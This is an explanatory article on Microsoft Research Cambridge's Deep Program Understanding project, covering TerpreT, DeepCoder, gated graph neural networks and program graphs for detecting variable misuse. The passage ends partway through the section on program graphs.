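# Deep Program Understanding at Microsoft Research Cambridge: TerpreT, DeepCoder, program graphs and CodeSearchNet

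## The project and the ideas it started from

Deep Program Understanding was a research project at Microsoft Research's lab in Cambridge, England, that applied machine learning to computer programs. Machine learning fits a model to data instead of relying on rules written by hand. In the mid-2010s it was improving quickly at handling images, speech and everyday language, and the Cambridge group wanted to apply it to source code, the text of programs. The project's web page, Microsoft Research's *Deep Program Understanding* (2017), gives the aim as teaching machines "to understand complex algorithms" with methods from programming languages, software engineering and machine learning.

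The group divided its work into three strands. The first applied machine learning and static analysis, which examines code without running it, to existing programs, in the hope of building better tools for finding bugs, retrieving documentation and verifying programs. The second was generating programs, mainly through program synthesis from examples, which means finding a program that turns each given input into its given output. The third was machine learning itself. Programs have more structure than a sequence of numbers or words, so the group designed neural networks that analyse and generate graphs, which are sets of points with connections between them. These networks also had uses beyond code, and one of the highlighted papers is about designing molecules. The fifteen highlighted papers date from 2015 to 2022.

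Four researchers appear repeatedly on the papers: Marc Brockschmidt, Daniel Tarlow, Alexander Gaunt and Miltiadis Allamanis. Only Brockschmidt worked on all the main systems. TerpreT and DeepCoder find programs from examples, gated graph neural networks and program graphs analyse existing code, and CodeSearchNet is a dataset and test for code search. His doctorate was on automated proofs that programs are correct. According to his speaker profile for Applied Machine Learning Days, he turned to machine learning because the automated methods did substantially worse than people proving things by hand. People from outside Microsoft Research also contributed a good deal. Matej Balog of the University of Cambridge worked on DeepCoder as an intern, and Yujia Li of the University of Toronto interned on gated graph neural networks. A collaborator at Simon Fraser University in Vancouver worked on program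 graphs, and CodeSearchNet's first author, Hamel Husain, was at GitHub, the code-hosting site.

The project seems to have wound down without a formal end. Its Microsoft Research page, created on 2 May 2017 and last changed on 3 March 2022, still labels it "active", but the newest paper on Microsoft Research's list of the project's publications dates from April 2022. Tarlow and Gaunt had dropped off that list long before then. The Airflow Summit, a software conference, introduces Tarlow as a lead of the coding work for Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of AI models. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists work by Gaunt on molecules in 2022. Allamanis was at Microsoft Research in 2022, according to ESEC/FSE's *Miltiadis Allamanis*, a conference profile, and at Google DeepMind according to the ESEC/FSE profile for 2023. It is unclear whether Brockschmidt has left. *Timewarp* (Klein, Foong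 and colleagues, 2023), a molecular simulation paper he co-wrote, notes that he did the work "while at Microsoft Research", which implies that he had left. PLDI's *Marc Brockschmidt*, a 2024 conference profile, still places him there but may be out of date. Pushmeet Kohli, a co-author of TerpreT, also went to DeepMind, where Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli* credits his team with the programming systems AlphaCode and AlphaEvolve.

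### Three lines of code

A short program in the language Python is enough to introduce the ideas that the project's papers take for granted. It reads two numbers and multiplies them:

```python
width = read_number()
height = read_number()
area = width * height
```

To run the program, a computer first splits the text into tokens, the smallest units that count as words or punctuation in the language. The third line has five: `area`, `=`, `width`, `*` and `height`. The whole program has fifteen, counting each bracket in the first two lines as a token.

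The computer then works out how the tokens fit together under the grammar of the language. The result is a syntax tree, and for the third line it looks like this:

```
assignment
├── area
└── multiplication
    ├── width
    └── height
```

This tree doesn't link the `width` in line 3 to the number stored in line 1. The data flow does, because it records where each variable's value is written and where it is later read. Line 1 writes `width`, line 2 writes `height`, and line 3 reads both. If the programmer had typed `area = width * width` instead, the tree would still be well formed and the program would still run, but no line would read the value from line 2, and the area would be wrong for every shape except a square. This is a variable misuse, a bug in which the programmer picks the wrong variable of an acceptable type.

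Neural networks work on numbers, so each token or tree node needs a numerical form. An embedding is a learned list of numbers that represents a token or node. Across many programs, `width` and `height` appear in similar contexts, so training tends to give them similar embeddings.

Training usually means gradient descent. Hide the last token of line 3 and let a network choose between `width` and `height`. It computes a score for each, $s_w$ and $s_h$, and converts the scores into probabilities:

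$$p(\text{height}) = \frac{e^{s_h}}{e^{s_w} + e^{s_h}}$$

If both scores start at 0, each variable gets a probability of 0.5. The error, or loss, is $-\ln p(\text{height})$, about 0.69. Its slope is $-0.5$ with respect to $s_h$ and $+0.5$ with respect to $s_w$. A step of size 1 against the slope moves the scores to $s_h = 0.5$ and $s_w = -0.5$, which raises the probability of `height` to 0.73 and reduces the loss to 0.31. In a real network, the scores depend on the embeddings and many other numbers, and the same calculus gives a slope for each of them.

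Gradient descent requires quantities that can change a little at a time. Program text has none, since nothing lies halfway between `*` and `+`. TerpreT was partly an attempt to get round this problem. The usual way to find an unknown program is to search, listing candidates and testing each one. Suppose the right-hand side of line 3 is missing, and the candidates consist of two variables, each `width` or `height`, joined by `+`, `-` or `*`. There are twelve candidates, and eight of them fit the example "width 2, height 2, area 4", because two plus two and two times two are both four. A second example, "width 3, height 4, area 12", leaves only `width * height` and `height * width`, which always give the same result. Twelve candidates are easy to test, but with ten operators in a row, applied from left to right, there would be $2 \times 6^{10}$, or about 121 million. Real languages also have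 far more than three operators and two variables.

### The naturalness hypothesis

A learned model can help with such a search only if programs follow patterns. The fullest argument that they do is *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017), which Allamanis wrote with Earl Barr of University College London, Premkumar Devanbu of the University of California, Davis, and Charles Sutton of the University of Edinburgh. The review was published in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2018. The four researchers start by asking why the statistics of names and layout should matter, when most program analysis ignores both because they don't change what a program computes. For example, the snippet computes the same thing if `width` is renamed to `q7` throughout.

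The answer in "A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness" is the naturalness hypothesis, which holds that "software is a form of human communication" and that large collections of it have statistical properties like those of natural language, which engineers can exploit to build better tools. The proposed cause is that programmers prefer to write and read familiar code, because it is easier to understand and maintain. Meanwhile, the growth of open-source software, which anyone may read and copy, had supplied billions of tokens to learn from, the "big code" of the title.

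The first evidence came from Hindle and colleagues, who in 2012 applied a simple language model, the n-gram model, to source code. It predicts each token from the $n-1$ tokens before it and multiplies the results to get the probability of a whole program:

$$P(t_1 \dots t_M) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(t_m \mid t_{m-n+1} \dots t_{m-1})$$

Researchers usually report the cross-entropy, $-\frac{1}{M}\log_2 P$, the average surprise per token in bits. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would score 2 bits, and a perfect model would score 0. Hindle and colleagues found code even less surprising than ordinary text by this kind of measure.

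Some of that predictability comes from fixed syntax. In the snippet, an opening and a closing bracket follow `read_number`, and a model gets credit for predicting them. Allamanis and colleagues similarly object that fixed syntax can inflate BLEU, a machine translation score that rewards matching strings of words. Names are harder to predict. An n-gram model with $n = 3$ uses only `width *` to predict the last token of line 3, and the previous `height` is nine tokens back. Later researchers added a cache that raises the probability of recently used tokens, which improved predictions significantly because programmers repeat names within short distances.

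Code also differs from text in ways that affect the design of a model. It runs, and small changes can alter its meaning completely. A reader can usually repair an English sentence with one wrong word, but a computer given the wrong variable will multiply the width by itself. Code is also formal, so a tool can recover the syntax tree of line 3 with certainty, while software for English has to deal with ambiguity. Finally, programmers constantly coin words, and the names they choose make up almost 70% of the characters in code.

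Code has a meaning for the people who read it as well as for the computer that runs it, and a mismatch between the two can point to a bug. Microsoft Research's *Learning from Source Code*, a blog post about the program-graph work, gives the example of a function called `getHeight` that returns a width. The computer runs it without difficulty, but anyone who knows the words can see the mistake.

The survey sorts models into three classes. Code-generating models assign a probability to whole pieces of code and can produce new ones. An early example from the Cambridge circle, the 2014 model by Chris Maddison and Tarlow, builds a syntax tree from the top down and rules out any variable that the program has not declared. At the end of line 3 it could suggest `width` or `height` but not `area`, which does not exist yet.

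Representational models take an encoding of existing code and predict a property of that code. Raychev and colleagues, for instance, linked the variables of a JavaScript program in a network and predicted all their names and types together. Pattern-mining models look for recurring structure without labels. Allamanis and Sutton used one to extract common fragments of syntax trees, which they called idioms. Lines 1 and 2 of the snippet, which store the result of `read_number()` under a name, would make a small idiom. The results of pattern-mining models are hard to evaluate because there is no agreed list of the patterns a method should find.

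Allamanis and colleagues reported that, as of 2017, no code-generating model produced code that always parsed, compiled and ran. Models did assign lower probabilities to buggy code than to correct code, and in one study they found defects about as well as FindBugs, a popular bug-finding tool. Industry had made little use of this, and Allamanis and colleagues suspected that false alarms were the reason, since correct code can also be rare. This limits the naturalness hypothesis as a basis for finding bugs, because such models measure how common code is, not whether it is correct.

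Another worry was a shortage of data. Programmers reuse shared functions through libraries, so a given function tends to occur only once in a project, whereas thousands of news articles may describe the same event. Asked whether they believed in the power of large data, the authors answered, "Yes, but we do not have sufficient data". Even compiling thousands of projects to analyse them was infeasible, because each one handles its dependencies on other software differently. The survey also lists models too large for a developer's machine, weak measures of success, and the lack of a common benchmark for code completion.

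The answer on data is now the most dated. Large language models, which learn to predict the next token from very large collections of text and code, have since done very well at completing and editing programs. Miltos Allamanis's staff page at Google Research lists a later paper of his on what explains this success.

### What to learn and what to leave to exact tools

In 2017 the shortage of data affected the project's main design question, which was what part of a programming task a model should learn and what part should be left to exact tools such as compilers and solvers. Allamanis described this tradeoff in slides for a talk while he was at Microsoft Research. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, finds patterns in noisy data, but it needs many samples and has trouble with structured data. Methods based on program structure give results that people can interpret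 and verify, but they require manual work that only specialists can do.

The snippet shows why neither is enough alone. A compiler-style check can establish that `height` has a value by line 3, and a search can confirm that a candidate expression gives 12 for 3 and 4, but neither can tell that `area = width * width` is suspicious. To detect that, a tool must have learned from other people's programs that an area is usually a width times a height.

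Allamanis and colleagues describe two ways of combining the approaches. Researchers can relax a formal system into a probabilistic one, but it then loses guarantees such as soundness, which means that whatever the system proves about a program is true. Alternatively, they can keep the exact procedure and use learning only to choose where it searches first. The second option is safer because a bad prediction wastes time but cannot make the procedure accept a wrong program.

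A related choice is whether to build the rules of a language into a model or let it learn them. Maddison and Tarlow looked up which variables existed, while Amodio and colleagues built a much more complex model to learn such constraints. According to the survey, built-in structure should do better when data is scarce, but it takes more work to design and debug. If so, how much to build in depends on how much code is available to learn from.

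The Cambridge systems divided the work between machine learning and conventional algorithms in different ways. With program graphs, ordinary program analysis works out the data flow, and a neural network learns from the result. DeepCoder learns to predict which operations a program is likely to contain, then uses an exact search to find the program. Gaunt and colleagues used TerpreT to compare the two approaches directly. They could describe a synthesis problem once, then try to solve it with both gradient descent and constraint solvers, which find values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

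## Finding programs from examples: TerpreT and DeepCoder

Research on program synthesis from examples goes back to the 1970s. Its best-known product is FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that works out a text transformation from a few cells the user has filled in. FlashFill and similar tools find programs by exact search. In the mid-2010s, machine learning researchers began training neural networks with an attached memory to carry out simple algorithms, which made gradient descent look like a possible alternative. In *TerpreT*, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) set out to compare the two approaches on identical problems, which they believed nobody had done before. They also wanted to produce readable source code, because a network with a memory keeps the algorithm it learns in its weights, and the only way to find out what it does is to run it.

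### One interpreter, four solvers

TerpreT is a small language for describing interpreters, the software that runs a program step by step. The description leaves the program itself blank and puts unknown parameters in its place. The introductory example is a tape of five cells, each holding 0 or 1. The input fills the first two cells, and a rule fills each later cell by looking at the two before it:

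```
cell 3 = rule[cell 1, cell 2]
cell 4 = rule[cell 2, cell 3]
cell 5 = rule[cell 3, cell 4]     (the output)
```

The unknown program is a rule table with four entries, one for each pattern of two cells. There are sixteen possible tables, and eight of them fit an example with input 1, 0 and output 1.

A compiler translates this description for four solvers. For Z3, it writes every step as a logical formula, and Z3 searches for values of the four entries that make the whole formula true. Sketch receives the interpreter as a program with holes. It fills the holes to fit its examples, then checks the completed program against the full specification. If the program fails on an input, Sketch adds that input to its examples and tries again. For integer linear programming, the compiler gives each possible value of each cell and table entry its own variable, and linear equations keep the variables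 consistent. The solver, Gurobi, must set the variables that stand for the program to 0 or 1. Dropping that requirement makes the problem easier, but the answer may then contain fractions that don't correspond to any program.

Gradient descent needs fractions to work at all. Each table entry gets a probability of being 1, computed from adjustable scores in the same way as the choice between `width` and `height` earlier. Write $r_{10}$ for the probability that the entry for the pattern 1, 0 is 1, and so on. With the input 1, 0, cell 3 is 1 with probability $p_3 = r_{10}$, and cell 4 is 1 with probability $p_4 = (1-p_3)\,r_{00} + p_3\,r_{01}$. The output adds up all four cases:

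$$p_5 = (1-p_3)(1-p_4)\,r_{00} + (1-p_3)\,p_4\,r_{01} + p_3(1-p_4)\,r_{10} + p_3\,p_4\,r_{11}$$

If every entry starts at 0.5, the correct output has a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Raising $r_{10}$ to 0.8 increases the probability to 0.62 and reduces the loss to 0.48. Every step is now smooth, which makes this a differentiable interpreter and lets gradient descent adjust the program.

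The formula treats the values it combines as independent, but they aren't. Cell 3 is a copy of the entry for 1, 0, and the output may depend on that same entry again. A real program must use the same value both times, while the relaxed version can give some weight to using 0 in one place and 1 in the other. If gradient descent drives every probability to 0 or 1 and the loss to zero, the result is a valid program. It can also stop at probabilities between 0 and 1, which don't define a program that can be run.

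### The Parity Chain

Gaunt and colleagues built a very simple problem, the Parity Chain, to show how this happens. The task is to find the values of $K$ bits arranged in a ring, given that one bit is 0 and every neighbouring pair matches. A person can solve it by going round the ring and setting each bit to 0, and the three other solvers also solve it easily.

Suppose gradient descent has reached a point where one bit has a neighbour fixed at 0 on its left and a neighbour fixed at 1 on its right. If $\mu$ is the probability that the middle bit is 1, it matches the left neighbour with probability $1-\mu$ and the right one with probability $\mu$. Gradient descent tries to increase the sum of the logarithms, $\ln(1-\mu) + \ln\mu$, whose slope is

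$$-\frac{1}{1-\mu} + \frac{1}{\mu}$$

At $\mu = 0.5$ this is $-2 + 2 = 0$. A small move towards 0 helps the left pair as much as it hurts the right pair, and a larger move in either direction makes the total worse. The neighbours don't move either, because the conversion from scores to probabilities flattens near 0 and 1. The ring can therefore get stuck with runs of ones among the zeros and a 0.5 at each boundary. Gaunt and colleagues proved that there are at least $2^{(K-1)/2}$ such traps, or more than 46,000 for a ring of 32 bits.

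They also measured how often gradient descent reached the right answer from random starting points, because a large number of traps wouldn't matter if it rarely fell into them.

| Length of ring | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tuning | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of 100 tuned settings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| Average of tuned settings | 84% | 42% | 21% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

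Tuning included adding random noise to the gradient, which can help the search escape a local minimum. Tuning helped a good deal at moderate lengths, but it required trying many settings. The 80% at length 64 is an anomaly that came from one lucky combination of settings for which the starting point hardly mattered.

### Twelve tasks

The main comparison used twelve tasks on four kinds of machine. The Turing machine reads and writes a tape, and the Boolean circuits combine bits with logic gates. The other two run programs with loops and branches. In the Basic Block model, every instruction ends with a choice of where to go next, while the Assembly model runs its lines in order unless it reaches a jump. Each solver had 5 to 16 examples per task, and the exact solvers had a four-hour limit.

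| Tasks solved, out of 3 each | Gradient descent (best settings) | Integer linear programming | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Boolean circuits | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Basic Block | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Assembly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The totals make gradient descent look better than it was, because it usually had 2,400 runs per task across 120 settings, while the other solvers had a single untuned run. In one of its six successes, only one of the 2,400 runs worked. Its most striking failure was on the circuits. Z3 found a full adder, a circuit that adds three bits, in 1.9 seconds, but all 2,400 gradient descent runs failed. When Gaunt and colleagues let them run five times as long, three succeeded.

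Sketch was slower than Z3 on most of the small tasks but was the only solver to finish the large ones. A shorter version of the paper, *TERPRET* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016), attributes both results to the extra processing that Sketch does beforehand. The design of the machine also mattered a lot. Sketch took 5,493 seconds to find a program that fetches a given element from a linked list in the Basic Block model and 16.8 seconds in the Assembly model, although the two models can express the same programs. No solver could find a program that merges two sorted lists, even in 40 hours.

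Gaunt and colleagues accepted that constraint solvers had performed better, but they gave two reasons to continue with gradient descent. The first is that it benefits from having more gates and wires than the solution needs. On a tiny circuit problem, allowing three of each instead of two increased the success rate from 36% to 60%, and extra gates and wires helped with the full adder too, whereas they usually slow a constraint solver down. This is useful when nobody knows how large the program needs to be, and a clean-up step can remove the surplus gates afterwards. The second reason is that a differentiable interpreter can be one component of a larger system that trains as a whole, such as one that also interprets images. Neither reason makes gradient descent competitive at pure search, the task they had measured. They concluded that machine learning had more to offer if synthesis became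 a problem of recognising patterns across large amounts of data.

### DeepCoder

Balog, Gaunt and colleagues followed that advice in *DeepCoder* (2016). They objected that differentiable interpreters solve each problem from scratch, so solving one doesn't help with the next. They instead trained a network on a large number of synthesis problems and used its predictions to guide an exact search. They released the paper in November 2016 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2017.

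DeepCoder writes programs in its own domain-specific language (DSL), a small language restricted to one kind of task, in this case manipulating lists of whole numbers. It has 15 functions, such as SORT, REVERSE, SUM and FILTER. Some of these need a smaller function, or lambda, to complete them: MAP applies a lambda such as "multiply by 4" to every number in a list, and FILTER keeps the numbers that pass a test such as "less than 0". There are 19 lambdas, so the network has 34 items to choose from. A program is a sequence of function calls, each of which can use the inputs or any earlier result. The paper's main example has four:

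| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Input | −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11 |
| FILTER (<0) | −17, −3, −5, −9, −8 |
| MAP (*4) | −68, −12, −20, −36, −32 |
| SORT | −68, −36, −32, −20, −12 |
| REVERSE | −12, −20, −32, −36, −68 |

A person could guess much of this from the input and output alone, because the outputs are all negative, all divisible by 4, and sorted from high to low. The network learns to pick up such clues.

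The training data was easy to make because Balog and colleagues generated it themselves. They enumerated programs in the DSL and threw out those with a redundant step or a shorter equivalent. For each remaining program, they worked backwards from the permitted range of outputs to find suitable inputs, then ran the program to get the outputs. This method can supply millions of programs with examples, and nobody has to label them because each program's text shows which functions it contains.

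The network turns each number from −256 to 255 into an embedding of 20 values. It passes each input-output pair through three layers of 256 units, averages the results over the five examples, and produces 34 separate probabilities, one for each function or lambda. In an early version with only two values per number, the embeddings arranged the integers by size, by sign and by whether they were even.

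The most effective way of using these probabilities was a search that Balog and colleagues call "sort and add". It ranks the 34 items by probability and tries every program that uses only the most likely ones. If none fits the examples, it adds the next item and starts again. To estimate the time saved, they assume that searching programs of length $T$ with $C$ available items takes time proportional to $C^T$. The example program uses six items: FILTER, "less than 0", MAP, "multiply by 4", SORT and REVERSE. Restricting the search to those six reduces the number of candidates of length 4 from $34^4$, or about 1.3 million, to $6^4 = 1{,}296$.

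The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. If five unnecessary items rank above the last one needed, the search has to go up to eleven items. The searches from one item to eleven then add up to about 40,000 candidates, still only 3% of the full number. The formula is a simplification because it leaves out that a function can take different earlier results as its input. For length 3 it gives about 39,000 programs, but the actual number is around two million.

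### How much the network helped

The smaller experiment used 500 test programs of length 3, each with five examples. Each program behaved differently from every training program on at least one input. The baseline ran the same search but ranked the functions by how common they are in general. The measure was the time limit needed to solve a given share of the programs.

| Search method | 20% solved: baseline | 20% solved: with network | 60% solved: baseline | 60% solved: with network |
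|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 41 ms | 2.7 ms | 314 ms | 110 ms |
| Sort-and-add enumeration | 80 ms | 1.3 ms | 861 ms | 27 ms |
| λ², an existing synthesis tool | 18.9 s | 0.23 s | 84.2 s | 13.5 s |

Depth-first search tries all the programs that start with one function before trying another first function. It benefited least from the network, probably because the network predicts whether a function occurs anywhere in the program, while this search depends on choosing the right first function. Sketch, which performed best in the TerpreT comparison, took more than 1,000 seconds to solve 20% of the programs without the network and 2.13 seconds with it.

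These speedups are large, but the problems were already easy. The team's depth-first search tests about three million programs a second, so it can cover every program of length 3 in under a second. There are around ten billion programs of length 5, and searching them all would take nearly an hour. Balog and colleagues tested 100 programs of this length with a network trained only on programs of length 4. Its predictions made depth-first search, sort-and-add enumeration and λ² significantly faster. Without the network, sort-and-add enumeration exceeded a limit of 10,000 seconds in two cases, so its measured speedup is a lower bound. Across the experiments, the predictions made the search for many programs ten to a thousand times faster.

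Balog and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to write the whole program token by token without the search. It needed 292 seconds to solve 20% of the length-3 programs and was competitive with the other methods only at lengths 1 and 2. They noted that a more sophisticated version might do better.

DeepCoder could solve only the simplest problems on programming competition websites. One example in the paper asks for the lowest price of $k$ paintings, which can be found by sorting the prices, taking the first $k$ and adding them up. The DSL has no explicit loops, although functions such as SORT loop internally, and it can't express the more complex algorithms that most competition problems require. DeepCoder didn't read the problem descriptions, and Balog and colleagues admitted that five examples with numbers as large as 256 probably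 give more information about a program than the examples a competition would supply.

### The claim that it copied code

DeepCoder's search builds each candidate program from the functions of its DSL, and the team generated its training programs by enumeration. In February 2017, however, it became known, wrongly, for copying existing code. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s new AI sucks at coding* (2017) reported that it solved problems by "reusing lines of code cribbed from other programs", and Communications of the ACM's *Software Synthesis Learns By Example* described a system that could search a database of code snippets, which DeepCoder did not have.

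*Stop saying DeepCoder steals code from StackOverflow*, a blog post by Salesforce AI researcher Stephen Merity, describes how the story grew. Journalists had simplified the method to piecing together lines of existing code. Later articles turned that into copying, then stealing, and finally stealing from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Brockschmidt corrected the claim in Nextgov's *Microsoft’s AI is Learning to Write Code by Itself, Not Steal It* (2017), saying that the system looks through "all possible programs you could write with this language" up to a certain length. He said it was intended for people who can't or don't want to code but can specify their problem.

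Merity also pointed out that a program may fit all the examples but still not be the one the user wanted, a weakness the headlines didn't mention. For a width and height of 2, for example, adding and multiplying both give 4.

### What became of both ideas

Today's coding models are large language models that write programs token by token, the approach that did worst in the DeepCoder experiments. They write in full programming languages and work from plain-language descriptions. DeepCoder's longest test programs had five lines. METR, which evaluates AI models, now reports that their abilities in AI research and development are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

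Researchers continued to combine prediction with search for some time. In 2019, MIT researchers presented SketchAdapt, which writes the parts of a program that resemble its training data and leaves blanks for a search to fill. Researchers still use DeepCoder's task domain in 2026, now mainly to test whether a model can recombine what it has learned. The domain suits this purpose because they can control exactly which programs a model is trained on. They can't do this with a language model trained on much of the internet.

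Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) returned to gradient descent in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*. Their system, the Neural Language Interpreter, learns both a vocabulary of operations and a network that executes them one at a time. For a new task, it guesses a program from the examples and then improves the guess by gradient descent. The system trains on millions of tasks beforehand, which answers the objection raised in the DeepCoder paper. Gradient descent can still get stuck in local optima, so on DeepCoder tasks the system starts from 1,024 variations of the guess.

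In a simple test of the gradient search, Macfarlane and colleagues trained the system to shift a list left by one to five places and then gave it shifts of six to ten. It scored 99% with the search and 0% without. It had learned one token for a shift of one place and another for a shift of two, and it combined them to make longer shifts.

On DeepCoder tasks, the results depended on how the test programs differed from the training programs. Compared with the Latent Program Network, an earlier system that squeezes a whole program into a single embedding, the new one did better in two of the splits:

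- longer programs, with one to four lines in training and five in the test;
- programs that mix two groups of operations that had always appeared separately in training.

The older system did better when the test reversed the usual order of the two groups, and when a familiar operation had to work with new lambdas. Both systems were competitive with ExeDec, even though ExeDec is trained on the correct programs and they can learn from inputs and outputs alone. One of TerpreT's aims was to produce source code that a programmer could read and edit, but the Neural Language Interpreter's programs are sequences of learned tokens. It also has no conditional branches.

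In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) studied how to split DeepCoder tasks into steps. One network proposes the next intermediate result, and another writes the code that produces it. For example, to turn 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 into 14, 4, a good first target is 7, −1, 2, −2, −1, which only requires subtracting 2 from each number. The usual training method rewards the first network for matching the intermediate results of a reference program. Zenkner and colleagues also rewarded it for proposing targets that the second network could easily reach. This raised the share of tasks solved from 66.5% to 73.6%, and from 33.3% to 40.7% on programs longer than those in training. The proposed targets matched the reference 31.7% of the time, down from 79.2%, but they led the second network to the correct code more often.

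They also tried Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose language model from 2024. Without extra training, it solved 5 of 200 DeepCoder tasks directly and 15 when it worked in steps. Training on the DSL raised the total to 56, and a further round with the new reward raised it to 69. An equally long round without the reward reached 61, a difference of eight tasks based on a single training run.

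## Reading code as a graph: from memory safety to misused variables

To analyse existing programs rather than write new ones, the Cambridge group developed a neural network that takes a graph as its input. Li, Zemel and colleagues (2015) called it the gated graph neural network (GGNN) in *Gated Graph Sequence Neural Networks*. They wanted to use it to prove that programs are memory-safe, meaning that the programs never follow a pointer (a stored memory address) to a place that holds no valid data.

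### How the network passes messages

Each node of the graph has a state, which is a list of numbers. At the start, the first few numbers carry any marks the user wants to put on the node, and the rest are zeros. At every step, each node sends a message along each of its edges. The message is the node's state multiplied by a learned matrix, with a separate matrix for each type and direction of edge. Node $v$ adds up the messages that arrive:

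$$a_v = \sum_{u \to v} M_{k(u,v)}\,h_u$$

Here $h_u$ is the state of a neighbour $u$, and $k(u,v)$ is the type of the edge between them. A gated recurrent unit, a component borrowed from networks that process sequences, then combines the total with the node's old state:

$$z = \sigma(W^z a_v + U^z h_v), \qquad r = \sigma(W^r a_v + U^r h_v)$$

$$\tilde{h} = \tanh\big(W a_v + U(r \odot h_v)\big), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = (1-z)\odot h_v + z \odot \tilde{h}$$

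The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The gate $r$ controls how much of the old state goes into the proposed new one, $\tilde{h}$. The gate $z$ controls how far the node's state moves towards that proposal. If a number in the old state is 0.2, its proposed replacement is 0.8 and $z$ is 0.75, the new value is $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.65$.

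Earlier graph networks, which Scarselli and colleagues described in 2009, repeated their updates until the states stopped changing. They guaranteed this by making every update shrink the difference between any two sets of states. The final states didn't depend on the starting ones, so marking nodes at the start had no effect on them. Influence also faded with distance. For a simple ring of nodes, Li and colleagues showed that if each step shrinks differences by a factor $\rho$, the effect of one node on another $d$ edges away is smaller than $\rho^d$. With $\rho = 0.5$, less than a thousandth remains after ten edges. The GGNN stops after a fixed number of steps, five or ten in Li and colleagues' experiments, whether or not the states have settled. Training takes more memory because it stores every intermediate state, but the updates no longer have to shrink differences.

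Their example is a network that learns whether the arrows of a graph lead from node $s$ to node $t$. The state of $s$ starts as (1, 0), the state of $t$ as (0, 1), and all the others as (0, 0). Suppose the matrix for forward edges copies the first number and drops the second. Ignoring the gates, the 1 from $s$ then travels one edge further at each step. In the graph $s \to a \to t$, it reaches $a$ after one step and $t$ after two. The state of $t$ now has a 1 in both places, which a simple classifier can detect. A fixed number of steps limits the range, since five steps can't carry the 1 to a node six edges away.

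Some tasks need a series of outputs, such as the nodes along a route. The sequence version produces these in rounds, with one GGNN predicting the next output and another updating the marks on the nodes, which become the starting states for the next round. On a shortest-path task, it gave perfect answers after 50 training examples, while an LSTM, a standard network for sequences, scored 10.5% after 950. The task suited the graph network because the LSTM had to read the graph as a long list of edges.

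### Describing memory to a verifier

One of the programs in the paper joins two linked lists by walking along the first list, `a`, to its end and attaching the second, `b`. To prove that the loop is safe, a verifier needs an invariant, a statement that holds when the loop begins and after every pass. If `cur` is the current position, the invariant is

$$\exists t.\ \mathsf{ls}(a, cur) * \mathsf{ls}(cur, \text{NULL}) * \mathsf{ls}(b, t)$$

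This means there is a list from `a` to `cur`, another from `cur` to the end, and a third starting at `b`. The star means the three lists occupy separate parts of memory. Li and colleagues used the network to find formulas like this, which is the hardest part of the proof.

Their method runs the program a few times and takes snapshots of its memory as graphs, with addresses as nodes and pointers as edges. The network writes the formula one piece at a time. After each piece, it marks the nodes that the formula now covers, so it doesn't describe them twice. A conventional tool then checks whether the formula is enough to prove the program safe. As in DeepCoder, this exact check catches wrong predictions.

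To get training data, the group listed 327 formulas with three program variables and generated 498 memory graphs for each, about 160,000 pairs. The test formulas did not appear in training. The network got 89.96% of them right, against 89.11% for the group's previous system, which relied on features that experts had designed by hand for this problem. The accuracy was practically the same, but the network saved the experts that work. The group also used the predicted invariants to prove several list programs correct, including insertion sort.

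### Turning source code into a graph

Source code takes more preparation to treat as a graph than computer memory, where pointers already link the parts. In *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017) started with the syntax tree and added edges for other relations that ordinary program analysis can find. The main ones are visible in the three-line program from earlier, which reads `width` and `height` and then computes `area = width * height`.

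| Edge | What it links | Example from line 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Child | A node of the syntax tree to the parts below it | The multiplication to `width` |
| NextToken | A token to the one after it | `width` to `*` |
| LastWrite | A variable to the places where it may last have received a value | `width` to `width` in line 1 |
| LastRead | A variable to the places where the program may last have used it | None, as line 3 is the first to use either input |
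| ComputedFrom | An assigned variable to the variables in the expression | `area` to `width` and `height` |

Some of the ten types of edge link an argument to the name of the parameter it fills, or a return statement to its function. Each type has a reverse version, which helps information spread faster. A variable may have several LastWrite edges if the program branches, and inside a loop its last use can appear later in the code.

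The starting state of a variable's node combines the variable's name and type. The method splits a name such as `classTypes` into "class" and "types" and averages their embeddings. It combines the type's embedding with those of all the more general types it belongs to. A list of whole numbers and a list of text strings are different types but share a general list type, so the network can partly interpret a kind of list that wasn't in its training data. This requires code that compiles, in a language such as C# that fixes each variable's type in advance.

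### Trying each variable in the slot

The best-known use of program graphs is finding variable misuse. One bug that the network found was in RavenDB, an open-source database. Simplified and rewritten in the style of the earlier snippet, the code was:

```
clazz = find_class("Root")
check_exists(clazz)
first = find_class("RecClass")
check_exists(clazz)                  (should be first)
check_equal("string", first.name)
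```

To examine line 4, the method replaces the variable with a blank node. It then adds a candidate node for each variable that would compile there, with the data-flow edges the variable would have in that position. The candidate `clazz` has a LastWrite edge to line 1 and a LastRead edge to line 2. The candidate `first` has a LastWrite edge to line 3 and no earlier use. After eight steps of message passing, the network scores each candidate's final state together with that of the blank and selects the highest-scoring candidate, in this case `first`. A programmer would also choose `first`, because line 2 has already checked `clazz` and nothing has checked `first`.

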